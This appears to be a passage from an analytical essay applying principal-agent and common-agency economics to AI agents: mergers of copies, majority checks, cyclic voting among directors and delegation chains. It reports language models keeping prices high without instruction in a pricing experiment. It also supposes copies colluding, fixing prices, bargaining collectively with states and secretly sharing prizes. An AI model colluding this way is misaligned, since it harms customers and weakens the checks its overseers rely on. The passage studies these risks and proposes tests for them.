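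Copies that act as one seller are harmful mainly where customers rely on them to compete. Mookherjee reports that when two suppliers become one, the principal loses if their products are substitutes and can gain if she needs both. Suppose a service costs nothing to produce, and the number of units sold is 12 minus its total price. If the service needs both a translator and a checker, two separate sellers each charge 4, so the total price is 8. A single seller charges 6, because it takes into account that a high price for one part reduces sales of the other. But if the two sellers offer the same product, competition pushes the price towards zero, and a merger raises it to 6.

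Tomašev and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Hammond and others, list price-fixing, blacklisting of competitors and market manipulation among the risks of collusion between AI agents. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's pricing experiment, language models kept prices high without being told to collude. This should be easier for copies of the same model, since each can predict how the other will respond to a price cut without communicating. A good test would run the same market twice, once with two copies of one model and once with two different models.

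Even honest copies are poor checks on one another. If three reviewers each make the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent of the time when they are copies that all make the same mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues warn against depending on too few underlying models, but one method they describe for checking work pays the agents who agree with the majority. Among copies, this would reward agents for making the shared mistake.

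Critch and Krueger also raise the possibility that AI systems which cooperate unexpectedly well could bargain collectively with states or large companies. In that case, a human who thought she had hired a thousand replaceable agents would face a single agent she couldn't easily replace.

### A company or a state as one human

Critch and Krueger count an institution as one human if it is aligned and organised well enough internally. Bernheim and Whinston require only a procedure that settles on one contract, which an institution can have without having consistent preferences.

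Suppose three directors use an AI purchasing system and must choose between suppliers A, B and C. The first director ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the system obeyed every majority vote, it could keep switching suppliers forever. If the directors vote on A against B and then on the winner against C, they choose C. If they start with B against C, they choose A. A model with one principal predicts her best contract from what each outcome is worth to her. With these three directors, the choice also depends on who sets the order of the votes.

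Common agency is the right model when departments give an AI company separate contracts instead of voting. In this model, bonuses for a shared result are weaker.

An institution may also be a chain of delegation. For example, a ministry acts for the government, and one of its officials buys the AI system. Like the lead AI in the market report example, the official has private information and interests of their own. The bank Credit Suisse allocated bonuses through a similar chain, according to a description that Buffa and colleagues cite. The board set aside a pool, the chief executive's team divided it among the divisions, and the division leaders divided their shares among smaller units. If a company buys AI services through such a chain, the person who writes the contract may be several layers below the people whose goals the model assigns to "the company".

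Who speaks for the institution also matters. Critch and Krueger warn that an AI system running a city's electricity grid could harm many people if it obeyed a single human who decided to shut it down. A developer could test whether an institution counts as one principal by separately asking several authorised people what the system should do in the same difficult cases. If their answers depend on their department, the system has several principals, even if the contract names only one.

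### Choosing the level at which to count

To choose a level, we can start from the decision we want to predict. The principals are everyone who sets a payment or rule that could change that decision, and the agents are everyone who decides separately how to respond. We can merge two parties if treating them as one wouldn't change the prediction. This rule is a suggestion based on the examples above, not an established result.

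Under this rule, we can analyze a user and her conversation on their own if we want to predict one answer, but not if we want to predict the next version of the model. Two copies count as one agent if they share a goal and all their information, but as two if they bid against each other. The relationship between the lead and the worker needs its own model unless the three conditions for costless delegation hold, in which case we can predict the customer's payoff as if she had contracted with both directly.

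The rule requires knowing the parties' objectives, which are hardest to determine for AI systems because a change of prompt can make cooperating systems compete. Applying the rule properly can also require solving two models, one that merges the parties and one that keeps them separate, and comparing the results.

Another difficulty is that the contract can affect whether copies of an AI count as one agent or several. If the programmer pays ten copies for the finished program, they may work as a team and act as one agent. If she instead pays a prize to the best copy, the ten compete, but they might secretly agree to share the prize and act as one agent again.
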